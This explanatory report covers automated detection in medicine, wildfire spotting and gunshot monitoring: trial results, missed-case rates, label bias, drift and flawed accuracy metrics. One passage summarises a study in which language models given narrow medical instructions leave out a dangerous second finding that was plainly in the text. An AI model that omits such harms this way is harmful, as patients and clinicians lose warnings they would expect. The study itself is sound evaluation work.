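During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An adenoma may be in view only briefly, so the task is more like watching Mackworth's dial than reading a mammogram is. Software can analyze the video at the same time and point out possible growths.

Sánchez describes two trials of software that helps doctors detect adenomas during colonoscopy. Repici and colleagues randomly assigned 685 patients to a colonoscopy with or without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with it and 40.4 percent without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the rate rose from 20.3 percent without the software to 29.1 percent with it. Most of the additional adenomas in the Repici trial were smaller than 10 millimetres, and neither trial measured whether patients later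 had fewer bowel cancers. The doctor still does the whole examination, so this kind of automation improves detection without saving labour.

### Wildfire cameras

Wildfire detection in California is an example outside medicine. The University of California San Diego manages ALERTCalifornia, a network of about 1,240 cameras used to spot wildfires. When the software detects possible smoke, it draws a red box around the area and shows a confidence level, and trained staff check the image before they act. The state fire agency, Cal Fire, uses the system in all 21 of its dispatch centres. In its first year there, the software alerted staff before the first emergency call more than 30 percent of the time, the network's communications manager told GovExec (2024). A Cal Fire chief gave a figure of 50 percent in PBS's *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*. Alert West, another camera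 platform, by its own count reported more than 900 California fires before the public did in 2025, according to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026).

This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. The figures come from people who run or use the cameras, and the figures don't include how many fires the cameras missed, how many false alarms staff had to dismiss or how much sooner crews arrived. But alerts and emergency calls both have recorded times, so it is fairly easy to establish which came first.

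Cameras also cannot see everything. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) models how many of 817 Californian fires in 2024 started within range of a camera. If cameras can see smoke 10 kilometres away, the answer is about half, and at 32 kilometres it is 93 percent. These are upper limits, since the model assumes that a camera detects every fire within range. (The paper argues for using drones instead, so its comparison is not a neutral one.)

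The cameras are most useful where few people live. A battalion chief told OPB (*Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*, 2026) that constant monitoring helps most with fires that would otherwise go a long time without an emergency call. Without automation, people would watch few of these camera views. If one person could watch 20 screens, the network would need 62 people on duty at all hours, and they would suffer the vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured.

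### Four kinds of gain

Automation can save hours, allow more frequent or wider monitoring, catch more events, or spare people unpleasant work. An organisation may get one of these gains without the others. MASAI both reduced the reading workload and increased detection, whereas colonoscopy software improves only detection. The wildfire cameras and automated track measurement on railways mainly add coverage.

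MASAI's 44 percent saving is in the number of readings, and the saving in hours may be a little smaller, because the trial dropped second readings only for lower-risk examinations, which are probably quicker to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. PRAIM could not measure any saving in time against ordinary reading, because it had no reading times for the control group. A hospital also has to pay for the software, and MASAI's economic analysis is not finished.

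Relief from tedious or harmful material is the gain with the least evidence. MASAI cut more than 48,000 readings, nearly all of normal mammograms, but neither it nor PRAIM measured whether radiologists felt less tired or bored. For some jobs, such relief could be the main benefit. A content moderator who no longer has to open every violent video is better off even if the software is no more accurate than a person. However, moderators who check only the videos the software is unsure about may see fewer videos that are more disturbing on average, so an employer would need to measure the effect on staff as well as the number of videos they are spared.

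### What the successes have in common

In each case the target is well defined. A radiologist looks for cancer, an endoscopist for adenomas and a dispatcher for smoke, and experts mostly agree on what counts. Developers also had many past examples. Vara's developers, for instance, trained and validated their models on more than two million images with biopsy results and the outcomes of later screenings.

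A person could also reject a false alarm before it did much harm. Radiologists dismissed most of the examinations in MASAI's highest risk group, and dispatchers look at the picture before they send a crew. This makes a fairly low threshold practical, because dismissing a false alarm takes a minute or two and prevents an unnecessary biopsy or fire engine dispatch.

Finally, people do find out whether a case was judged correctly, though sooner for some kinds of case than for others. A biopsy shows within weeks whether a flagged mammogram was a false alarm, and someone will eventually notice a growing wildfire. A missed breast cancer may take years to appear. MASAI could count such cases only because Sweden has cancer registries, and the researchers waited at least two years after each woman's screening before comparing the groups.

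## What is lost when a person never sees the cases judged low-risk?

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, including those the software scored lowest. Rule-out would remove even that reading for mammograms the software cleared, so nobody could catch a cancer it had missed in them. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many cancers screening would miss this way. It uses 114,229 screening mammograms made in San Francisco between 2006 and 2023, all read by radiologists, to work out what would have happened if software had cleared some of them first.

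Doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 12 months of 864 of these examinations (0.76 percent). Radiologists had recalled the woman in 716 of these cases (83 percent) and missed the cancer in the other 148. They had also made 9,176 recalls that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The researchers ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year, on the same images and tried a range of thresholds for clearing them.

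### Three ways to count the misses

The gross false omission rate is the ordinary one, the share of all cleared examinations that have cancer. At a threshold of 0.20, Mirai clears 85,220 examinations, 223 of them with cancer, so the gross rate is 0.26 percent.

However, the radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers, so those women would have received an all-clear with or without rule-out. The net false omission rate therefore counts only the 141 cancers the radiologists had caught, and comes to 0.17 percent.

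The adjusted net rate also allows for the possibility that radiologists read better when they have fewer examinations to read. Among the examinations that Mirai retains for them at this threshold are 66 cancers that they had originally missed. If they now catch a share r of these, the rate becomes

adjusted net rate = (141 − r × 66) ÷ 85,220

If r is 30 percent, radiologists find about 20 of the 66. That leaves 121 additional missed cancers, or 0.14 percent of the cleared examinations.

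| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Needless recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Retained cancers radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |

As in the invented stream, the rates are low mainly because the event is rare. At the higher threshold, the 141 lost cancers are 20 percent of the cancers radiologists had caught. At the lower threshold, the loss is 4 percent.

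Bernstein and colleagues describe the 0.20 threshold as mathematically optimal because it gives the highest value of Youden's J, which is the detection rate plus the specificity, minus one. But J gives equal weight to a percentage point of cancers and a percentage point of healthy women. With 131 cancer-free examinations for every cancer, clearing 131 of them raises J as much as missing one cancer lowers it. Few screening programmes would accept that trade-off, and Bernstein and colleagues do not recommend either threshold.

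### How many readings does each lost cancer save?

At the lower threshold, radiologists save 41,127 readings but miss 30 cancers they would have caught, or about 1,371 readings saved for each additional missed cancer. Raising the threshold to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 cancers, or only about 397 readings per cancer. The average over all the cleared examinations is 604, which overstates how many readings the second step saves per missed cancer.

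The trade-off between readings saved and cancers missed also worsens within that step. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 saves about 507 readings for each additional cancer missed, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 saves only about 302. A practice choosing a threshold should therefore look at how many cancers it would miss among the extra examinations that each increase clears.

The time saved is modest. PRAIM's radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal. At that rate, 1,371 readings take about six hours and 397 take less than two. The San Francisco radiologists probably needed longer because they sometimes had three-dimensional images to look through as well, but even at two minutes each, the 397 readings would take only 13 hours.

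The avoided recalls may outweigh the lost cancers. The lower threshold avoids about 81 needless recalls for each lost cancer, and raising it to 0.20 avoids about 30 more for each.

### Could better reading make up for the loss?

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a practice could clear 36 percent of its examinations with no overall increase in missed cancers. This is the 0.05 threshold with r at 30 percent. Radiologists would lose 30 cancers among the cleared examinations and gain about 39 of the 129 they had missed among the rest. (That is nine fewer missed cancers overall, which the paper rounds to zero.)

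Bernstein and colleagues call the 30 percent hypothetical and also try 10, 50 and 70 percent. At the lower threshold, radiologists would need to catch 23 percent of the 129 cancers for screening to miss no more than before. If they caught 10 percent, it would miss 17 more. At the higher threshold, screening would miss 75 more cancers than before even if radiologists caught all 66.

Radiologists might improve somewhat because they would have fewer images to read, cancers would be more common among those images, and they would know the software had not cleared them. But the lower threshold raises prevalence only from 0.76 to 1.1 percent, whereas Wolfe's radiologists cut their miss rate by more than half when prevalence rose to 50 percent. A threshold of 0.20 raises prevalence to 2.2 percent but loses far more cancers. Higher prevalence also mostly makes people readier to report a target, so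 finding extra cancers would probably bring extra false alarms, offsetting some of the 2,444 avoided recalls.

Many missed cancers also show little on a mammogram. In the Swiss study by Subelack and colleagues, 101 of the 119 interval cancers (85 percent) scored at least 5 out of 100 on the software used there. That share is close to the 87 percent of missed cancers that Mirai retains at its lower threshold. When radiologists later reviewed those 101 mammograms, they saw signs of cancer in only 37. If the same proportion held in San Francisco, about 47 of the 129 missed cancers would be visible, and radiologists would have to catch 30 of them to break even. The comparison is rough, because the software was different and the Swiss study counted cancers diagnosed up to two years after screening, but it suggests that 30 percent is optimistic.

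The count of 30 lost cancers is also subject to chance. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 43, and at the upper end even an r of 30 percent would not cover the loss. To measure r instead of assuming it, Bernstein and colleagues propose that radiologists read the same images without rule-out and then with it at several thresholds. They expect r to vary with the threshold.

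The simulation also covers only one institution, and its main figures do not distinguish early in situ cancers from aggressive ones. It does not break the results down by age or breast density, so it cannot show whether the lost cancers would fall mostly on one group of women. Cancers diagnosed after 12 months count as normal, which probably hides some that both the radiologists and Mirai missed. Mirai was at a disadvantage because it used only the two-dimensional images, even when the radiologists had more. A newer model might lose fewer cancers.

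### When two checkers miss the same cases

Organisations often add a second checker on the assumption that it will catch most of what the first one misses. How much it catches depends on whether the two tend to miss the same cases. If checker A misses a share p(A) of events and checker B a share p(B), the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance. It is zero when the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one checker does not change the chance that the other misses, and positive when the two tend to miss the same events.

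Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of 1,000 events. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same 10 events. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, which raises the share of events both miss from 0.01 to 0.037, or 37 events. If they always miss the same events, both miss all 100, and the second checker catches nothing the first missed.

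A correlation of 0.3 between Mirai's errors and the radiologists' is realistic. In the San Francisco data, if their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 38 of the same cancers at the 0.20 threshold. Both missed 82, which gives a correlation of 0.31. The radiologists had missed 37 percent of the cancers that Mirai cleared, compared with 10 percent of those it retained.

Whether this overlap does harm depends on how the organisation combines the two checkers. If either can raise the alarm, an event gets through only when both miss it, so overlap removes much of the protection. Under rule-out, radiologists catch a cancer only if the software retains the examination and they then recall the woman. A miss at either stage is enough to lose it:

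P(lost) = p(A) + p(B) − P(both miss)

At the 0.20 threshold, if radiologists read the remaining cases as they did before, screening misses 289 of 864 cancers, 223 because Mirai clears them and 66 because radiologists miss them afterwards. That is almost twice the 148 that radiologists missed without the software. The total would have been about 333 if the errors were independent, but Mirai and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. Clearing a cancer that radiologists would have missed anyway adds nothing to the total, which is why the net rate is lower than the gross one.

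Software and human readers will unavoidably fail to catch some of the same cancers, since a barely visible tumour is hard for anyone to find and one that has not yet formed cannot be found. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. The software caught 54 percent of all cancers but only 25 percent of interval cancers, whose mammograms human readers had passed. The Swiss software likewise gave an average score of 54 to interval cancers that radiologists could see in hindsight and 23 to those they could not.

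But radiologists and software do not miss all the same cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a commercial system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the software missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, against 21 millimetres for the 11 that a radiologist missed. The sample is small, and because it contains only disagreements, it cannot show how often both are wrong. The results suggest that a radiologist who reads every examination will catch some small cancers that the software passes, and that a programme that adopts rule-out would miss them.

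### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Software that clears chest X-rays has a longer record, but its results are harder to interpret. A screening mammogram is used to look for one disease, whereas a chest X-ray may show any of dozens of conditions. Doctors also have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some researchers count an X-ray as normal only if it shows no old scars or anatomical quirks, while others allow minor findings, which lets the software clear more images.

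*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies in which software sorted normal from abnormal chest X-rays. In the pooled results, the software detected 97.8 percent of abnormal images, and it cleared an average of 42 percent of all images. The review concludes that the technology is ready for clinical use, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as low and finds a high risk of bias in five of the studies.

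Two of the studies show that a false omission rate can mislead when the prevalence isn't given. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software missed a third of the abnormal images (1,011 of 3,033), but its false omission rate was only 0.1 percent because it cleared more than a million images. In a Danish study of 1,529 hospital X-rays, the software missed only 10 of 1,100 abnormal images, but its false omission rate was 7.7 percent because it cleared only 130 images. The Danish software was much better at detecting abnormal images, yet had a much higher false omission rate because most of the hospital's X-rays were abnormal.

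The Danish study also had a strong standard of comparison. Two chest radiologists judged each image without seeing the software's result, and a third settled disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's *ai autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. Against that standard, the hospitals' ordinary radiology reports had caught 72 percent of the abnormal images and the software 99 percent. Some of the difference may be findings that a radiologist saw but thought not worth reporting. Even so, the result supports clearing by machine, since the human reading that patients lose is itself far from perfect. But the software saved little work. It cleared 28 percent of the normal images, which was only 8.5 percent of all images. Vasilev and colleagues mistakenly list the 28 percent as a share of all images.

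In the largest live test, Vasilev and colleagues applied such software to 575,549 screening X-rays in Moscow. It cleared 55 percent of them, missed 290 abnormal images and cut costs by 44 percent. The review also reports that it raised no false alarms. That is hard to accept as a measure of accuracy, particularly since 45 percent of the X-rays counted as abnormal and the review gives the usual range as 1 to 20 percent. The reviewers reconstructed most of the studies' counts from published percentages, which may have introduced errors.

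A British trial shows more clearly what would be missed if software cleared X-rays without a radiologist. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system in the background at five NHS sites for a year while radiologists reported every X-ray as usual. The software classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where its result differed from the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses by the software, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

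Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05 percent of all 63,083 X-rays. The misses make up 0.25 percent, or one in 400, of the X-rays that the software would have cleared. This measure is closer to Bernstein's net rate than to the gross rate, because a lesion that both the software and the radiologist overlooked would have caused no disagreement for the experts to review.

To prevent such misses, the Moscow group proposes having two independent AI products read every image and clearing it only if both find it normal. Vasilev and colleagues expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors while keeping a 40 percent cost saving. If each product misses 2.2 percent of abnormal images, the pooled figure in their review, and their errors are independent, both will miss about 0.05 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 0.7 percent, about 14 times as many,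 though the second product would still cut misses by two-thirds. Two products trained on similar images and similar radiologists' reports could well miss more of the same abnormalities than a product and a person do, so a hospital would need to measure the overlap before relying on the pair.

### Losing the comparison

Storey and colleagues could count the software's misses only because radiologists were still reading every image. Bernstein's net rate also depends on radiologists reading everything. Once a hospital stops reading the cleared images, it can no longer find errors in the ordinary way, by comparing one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists keep reading a random selection of cleared X-rays. They doubt that waiting for doctors to report errors would be enough, because doctors seldom report problems with medical devices.

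Software that performs well before radiologists stop reading the cases it judges low-risk may not perform well afterwards. When researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from the earlier ones. Under rule-out, a shift like that could change the number of missed cancers without changing anything radiologists see.

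A radiologist's report also does more than sort images into normal and abnormal. Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray looks normal. Software that scores only the image cannot take that history and those symptoms into account. Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who rarely see normal images may become less sure of what normal looks like, and they worry about trainees, who can find it harder to confidently call an image normal than to spot disease. These concerns are plausible, but Nash and colleagues present them as risks to plan for and do not measure them.

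### Where software may clear images alone

In the European Union, a product may report low-risk cases without a person seeing them once it has a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device there. Oxipit's ChestLink, which was used in the Danish study, received one in March 2022 for reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. Vara's certificate of September 2026 extends the practice to mammograms, but only in organised screening programmes and not for women with symptoms. Vara says any rollout will follow national guidelines, and a programme does not have to adopt the system.

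The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main published study behind Vara's certificate, did not test this arrangement. PRAIM's radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations tagged as normal, and rule-out would leave cancers like these undiscovered until later. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence needed to support replacing the radiologist with autonomous software does not yet exist.

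In 2018 the FDA authorised software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. For mammograms, however, Bernstein and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that rule-out would require significant changes in policy and regulation. In June 2026 the FDA gave two chest X-ray products its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. Both products draft a report for a radiologist to check, according to Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*.

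In the United Kingdom, clearing X-rays without a person is illegal because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. NHS guidance allows AI to support that person's decision but not replace it. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80 percent of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5 percent endorsed autonomous AI. The medicines regulator has since accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, but this does not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

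## Why do rare and unexpected events slip past an automated monitor?

When software clears cases without human review, nobody notices the events it scores too low. Some events, such as a tumour that has barely formed, score low because there is almost nothing to see. Others are missed because of how people specified, trained or maintained the software, and an organisation has a better chance of preventing those misses.

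### The event is outside the question

A program trained to find lung nodules produces only a score for nodules. If the same scan shows a collapsed lung, the program cannot report it, however obvious. General-purpose AI models can describe anything in a text or image, but an organisation usually gives them a specific job, and a narrow instruction can also keep them from reporting anything else.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured this effect with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each combined a lung nodule with a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic received each description three times, each time with a different instruction. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the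 nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the second finding.

The last result is unsurprising, since the models followed their instructions. The result for the work-up request matters more, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would still expect a colleague to mention a collapsed lung. The models completed the requested work-up in 91 percent of cases, so they would have scored well on a test that graded only the nodule reports.

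The danger was in the text each model received, so errors in image recognition cannot explain the omissions. Shin also ran an image version, modelled on the gorilla study, that added a star or a faint disc to chest images. When asked to count pairs of ribs, the two OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported the star in 79 to 96 percent of images.

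Short answers seem to be part of the cause. When asked a single narrow question about the nodule, the models gave answers averaging 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request, and almost never mentioned the danger. With three questions, the answers were longer and Haiku mentioned the danger in 88 percent of cases, but the OpenAI models still left it out.

Shin then tried three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger under a narrow instruction, but so many of its answers were empty that only nine usable comparisons remained for the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, and in 96 percent even when the instruction said that any such mention would count as a failure. Models therefore do not always omit the danger under narrow instructions, and Shin suspects the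 difference comes from how developers train them to weigh obedience against safety.

A second model can also catch the omissions. Shin gave Sonnet the original descriptions along with GPT-4o mini's reports, which had left out the second danger in all 24 cases, and asked it to find any critical omissions. Sonnet caught the missing danger every time. On 24 other descriptions with no second danger, it raised three false alerts.

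The exact rates would probably differ in a hospital, because Shin built the descriptions from templates, other AI models graded the answers, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A buyer can still repeat the basic test on any system by running the same cases with a narrow request and an open one and comparing the reports.

### Examples are scarce

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that makes cancer more likely. Patients have regular endoscopies to catch cancer early, but well under 1 percent develop it each year. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition to build software that detects early cancer in these patients. Eleven teams trained their software on 3,095 images, of which only 158 showed neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it).

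The best entry had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning the software had a 92% chance of scoring a randomly chosen image with neoplasia higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%. How common neoplasia is does not affect AUROC, but it heavily affects precision, the share of flagged images that really show neoplasia.

The organisers measured precision at the threshold where the software caught 90 percent of neoplasia images. In the full test set, where 12 percent of images showed neoplasia, the best entry's precision was 32 percent. When the organisers resampled the images to include one with neoplasia for every 100 normal ones, the ratio they expect in practice, precision fell to 3.5 percent.

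Given 10,000 normal images and 100 showing neoplasia, software at that level would find 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 2,480 normal images. It flags roughly a quarter of normal images in both versions of the test, but the realistic version has many more normal images for each real finding.

A doctor is unlikely to tolerate 28 false alarms for every real finding, so a clinic would probably raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real findings. If the scores follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.0. Cutting false alarms to 2 percent of normal images would then lower the detection rate from 90 to about 47 percent without changing the AUROC.

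Scarce examples also make it hard to tell how good the software is. One team held back a fifth of the training images to test its model, which classified 97 percent of them correctly. But only 32 of the test images showed neoplasia, and the model missed 11 of those 32. Another team's model had an average AUROC of 0.95 in the team's own tests but 0.77 on a separate set of images. The team attributes the drop to differences between hospitals and imaging conditions, so scarcity may not be the only cause. All the entries caught the advanced cases that Jaspers and colleagues show as examples, but most did poorly on the subtle early ones that surveillance is meant to find.

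Jaspers and colleagues suggest training software on normal images and having it flag whatever differs from them. This would make better use of the 2,937 normal images, but no team tried it. Healthy tissue varies widely, so such software might also flag many harmless variations.

Chest X-ray models have a similar problem. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published research models on 466,135 X-rays from six countries, with thresholds set to catch 95 percent of cases of each abnormality. Even the two best models correctly cleared only 37 percent of X-rays without the abnormality, and about four in five of their flags were false. Small, local abnormalities such as nodules were harder for the models than widespread ones, with 15 percent of X-rays correctly cleared compared with 34 percent.

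### The labels repeat human misses

Collecting more examples helps only if someone labels them correctly. Many developers pay people to sort images into events and normal cases, and events are as rare for those people as for any other monitor. When they label an event as normal, the software learns to treat similar events as normal.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses a laboratory experiment in which students looked for blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. When 10 percent of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1 percent of them.

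Labelling companies usually ask several people about each image and take the majority answer. If seven people each miss 40 percent of events independently, the majority will miss about 29 percent. But if each misses 51.1 percent, the majority will miss about 52 percent, so adding people makes the labels slightly worse. Epping and colleagues also found that the share of missed blasts rose as they pooled more of the students' votes.

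They then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the authors work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 participants labelled images, 20 percent of which showed blasts. Other images with known answers were mixed in, and these gave the participants feedback and determined who won.

When blasts were equally rare among the feedback images, individuals who gave yes-or-no answers missed about 35 to 40 percent of them. Combining nine answers per image reduced the misses to 28 percent. A neural network trained on the combined labels missed 24 percent, so it reproduced most of the human error.

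A developer who tests software against the same faulty labels will not see this problem. Suppose the labellers miss 280 of 1,000 blasts. Software that reproduces their labels perfectly will appear to catch every blast, although it catches only 72 percent. Better software that also recognised the other 280 would appear to raise 280 false alarms. Epping and colleagues could measure the true error only because they had a correct answer for every image.

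One remedy was to make half of the feedback images blasts. Participants then missed fewer blasts among the images they were labelling but raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a change of criterion. A more effective remedy was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correct the answers with the formula

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The images with known answers provide estimates of α, which stretches or compresses the probabilities, and β, which shifts them all up or down. In one example, the crowd gave a group of images average probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.43, yet roughly three-quarters of the images were blasts. The correction moved many such images above 0.5, so they counted as blasts.

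When blasts made up 20 percent of the feedback images, correcting each person's answers and then the crowd's average reduced misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent. After the first correction alone, the crowd still missed more than half of the blasts. Networks trained on the fully corrected labels also missed fewer blasts than networks trained on any other labels from that feedback condition.

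The method needs cases with known answers, and blasts were far more common in this experiment than cancers are in screening. Developers of mammography software can avoid much of the problem by using biopsies and later diagnoses as labels. That is harder in content moderation or fraud detection, where a person's judgement may be the only label.

### Conditions change

People choose a threshold to suit the scores that the software is producing at the time. Suppose a new scanner then lowers every score in the invented stream of 10,000 cases by 20 points. A threshold of 60 now works as a threshold of 80 did before, so misses rise from 10 to 20 and flagged cases fall from 520 to 150. The software does not warn anyone that something is wrong, and staff may welcome the lighter workload.

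Such changes are called drift. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) report in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner or an update to its image-processing software can change a model's error rates even when its AUROC does not fall.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an example from a trial of Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites. The researchers had chosen the software's recall thresholds using mammograms from 2016, but ran it in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. The software still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98. After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds, and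 its recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. In an earlier part of the study, the software recalled 10.9 percent of women screened on a newer machine from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3 percent on the older one.

This drift produced too many flags, which people notice. Drift towards too few flags is much harder to detect when events are rare. The first period of the NHS trial covered 3,678 women, about 29 of whom would have had cancer at the trial's overall rate. If the software's detection rate had dropped from 90 to 80 percent, it would have missed about six cancers instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Well-documented cases of a deployed monitor drifting towards more misses without anyone noticing are hard to find, perhaps because such drift is uncommon or because the organisations affected had no way to measure it.

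Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Their models and thresholds stayed the same throughout the study, but calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in how well the system ranked patients. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 10 percent of the patients assigned a 10 percent risk go on to have the event. If their true risk rises to 20 percent while the system still assigns 10 percent, an alert set at 15 percent will miss them.

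In Kopanitsa's study, outcome records arrived too late to give early warning, but missing or delayed input data often gave an earlier sign. This is encouraging because staff can track input data without knowing outcomes, but the evidence comes from four unnamed systems in one organisation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cautions that the substitutes practitioners commonly use, such as changes in the input data and its quality, correlate only weakly with losses in performance. An organisation that watches only its inputs may therefore investigate harmless changes and overlook damaging ones.

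It is unclear how often deployed monitors get worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found that performance declined over time in 91 percent of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns against treating this as the rate for pathology software. Performance can also drop as soon as software is put into use. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that detection rates for bleeding in the brain were 7 to 8 percent lower in clinical use than on benchmarks.

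### Nobody checks the cleared cases

People investigate the cases that a monitor flags, so they soon learn about its false alarms. They learn about a miss only if the event comes to light some other way. If the monitor has H hits and M misses, and a share q of the misses comes to light, then

measured detection rate = H ÷ (H + q × M)

In the invented stream, a threshold of 60 gives 40 hits and 10 misses, a true detection rate of 80 percent. If only a fifth of the misses are discovered, the measured rate is 40 ÷ 42, or 95 percent. After the drift described above, the true rate falls to 60 percent, but the measured rate is still 88 percent. If no misses are discovered, the measured rate is 100 percent however many events the monitor misses.

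The detection rate of Google's mammography software depends on which cancers researchers count. It is 54 percent when measured with 39 months of follow-up, and 91 percent if they count only the cancers found at screening. The 54 percent figure includes some cancers that nobody could have seen at the time, but the 91 percent figure leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed.

A gunshot detector in New York had the same problem written into its contract. ShotSpotter uses microphones around the city to pick up possible gunfire, which software classifies and a company employee reviews before the police get an alert. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, gives the formula in the contract:

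score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

Every alert counts as a success, even if the police find no evidence of a shooting. A missed shooting counts as a failure only if the police learn of it from a 911 call or a patrol. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 78 percent. Adding 105 false alerts would have raised the score to 88 percent.

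In the months the auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, only 8 to 20 percent of the city's alerts led to a confirmed shooting. If 20 percent of Manhattan's 105 alerts were real, the system detected 21 of 51 known shootings, or 41 percent. The police department objects that an unconfirmed alert may still be real gunfire, and that evidence sometimes turns up later. In June 2023, officers could neither confirm nor rule out gunfire for 771 of 940 alerts. The 41 percent may therefore be too low, but it could also be too high, because it leaves out gunfire that the system missed and nobody reported.

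Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* confirmed the company's own accuracy figures, which were between 97.4 and 97.8 percent each year across all its clients. The auditors acknowledged that these figures depend on clients reporting errors, and they tested whether differences in how much clients report had distorted them. Such a test can identify a client that reports unusually little, but it cannot count gunshots that neither the system nor any client noticed.

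The lack of feedback can also affect the next version of the software. If a developer retrains the software on the organisation's records and treats cleared cases as normal, past misses are labelled as normal in the training data. If the developer uses only cases that people reviewed, the training data leaves those misses out. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that radiology software is often monitored manually and reactively, through informal user comments, retrospective audits and incident reports. Comments and incident reports seldom reveal a miss that nobody has noticed.

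### The same error at every site

People who monitor the same kind of thing make partly different mistakes, so one inspector catches events that another would have missed. But if every site uses the same model, all of them may miss the same kind of event.

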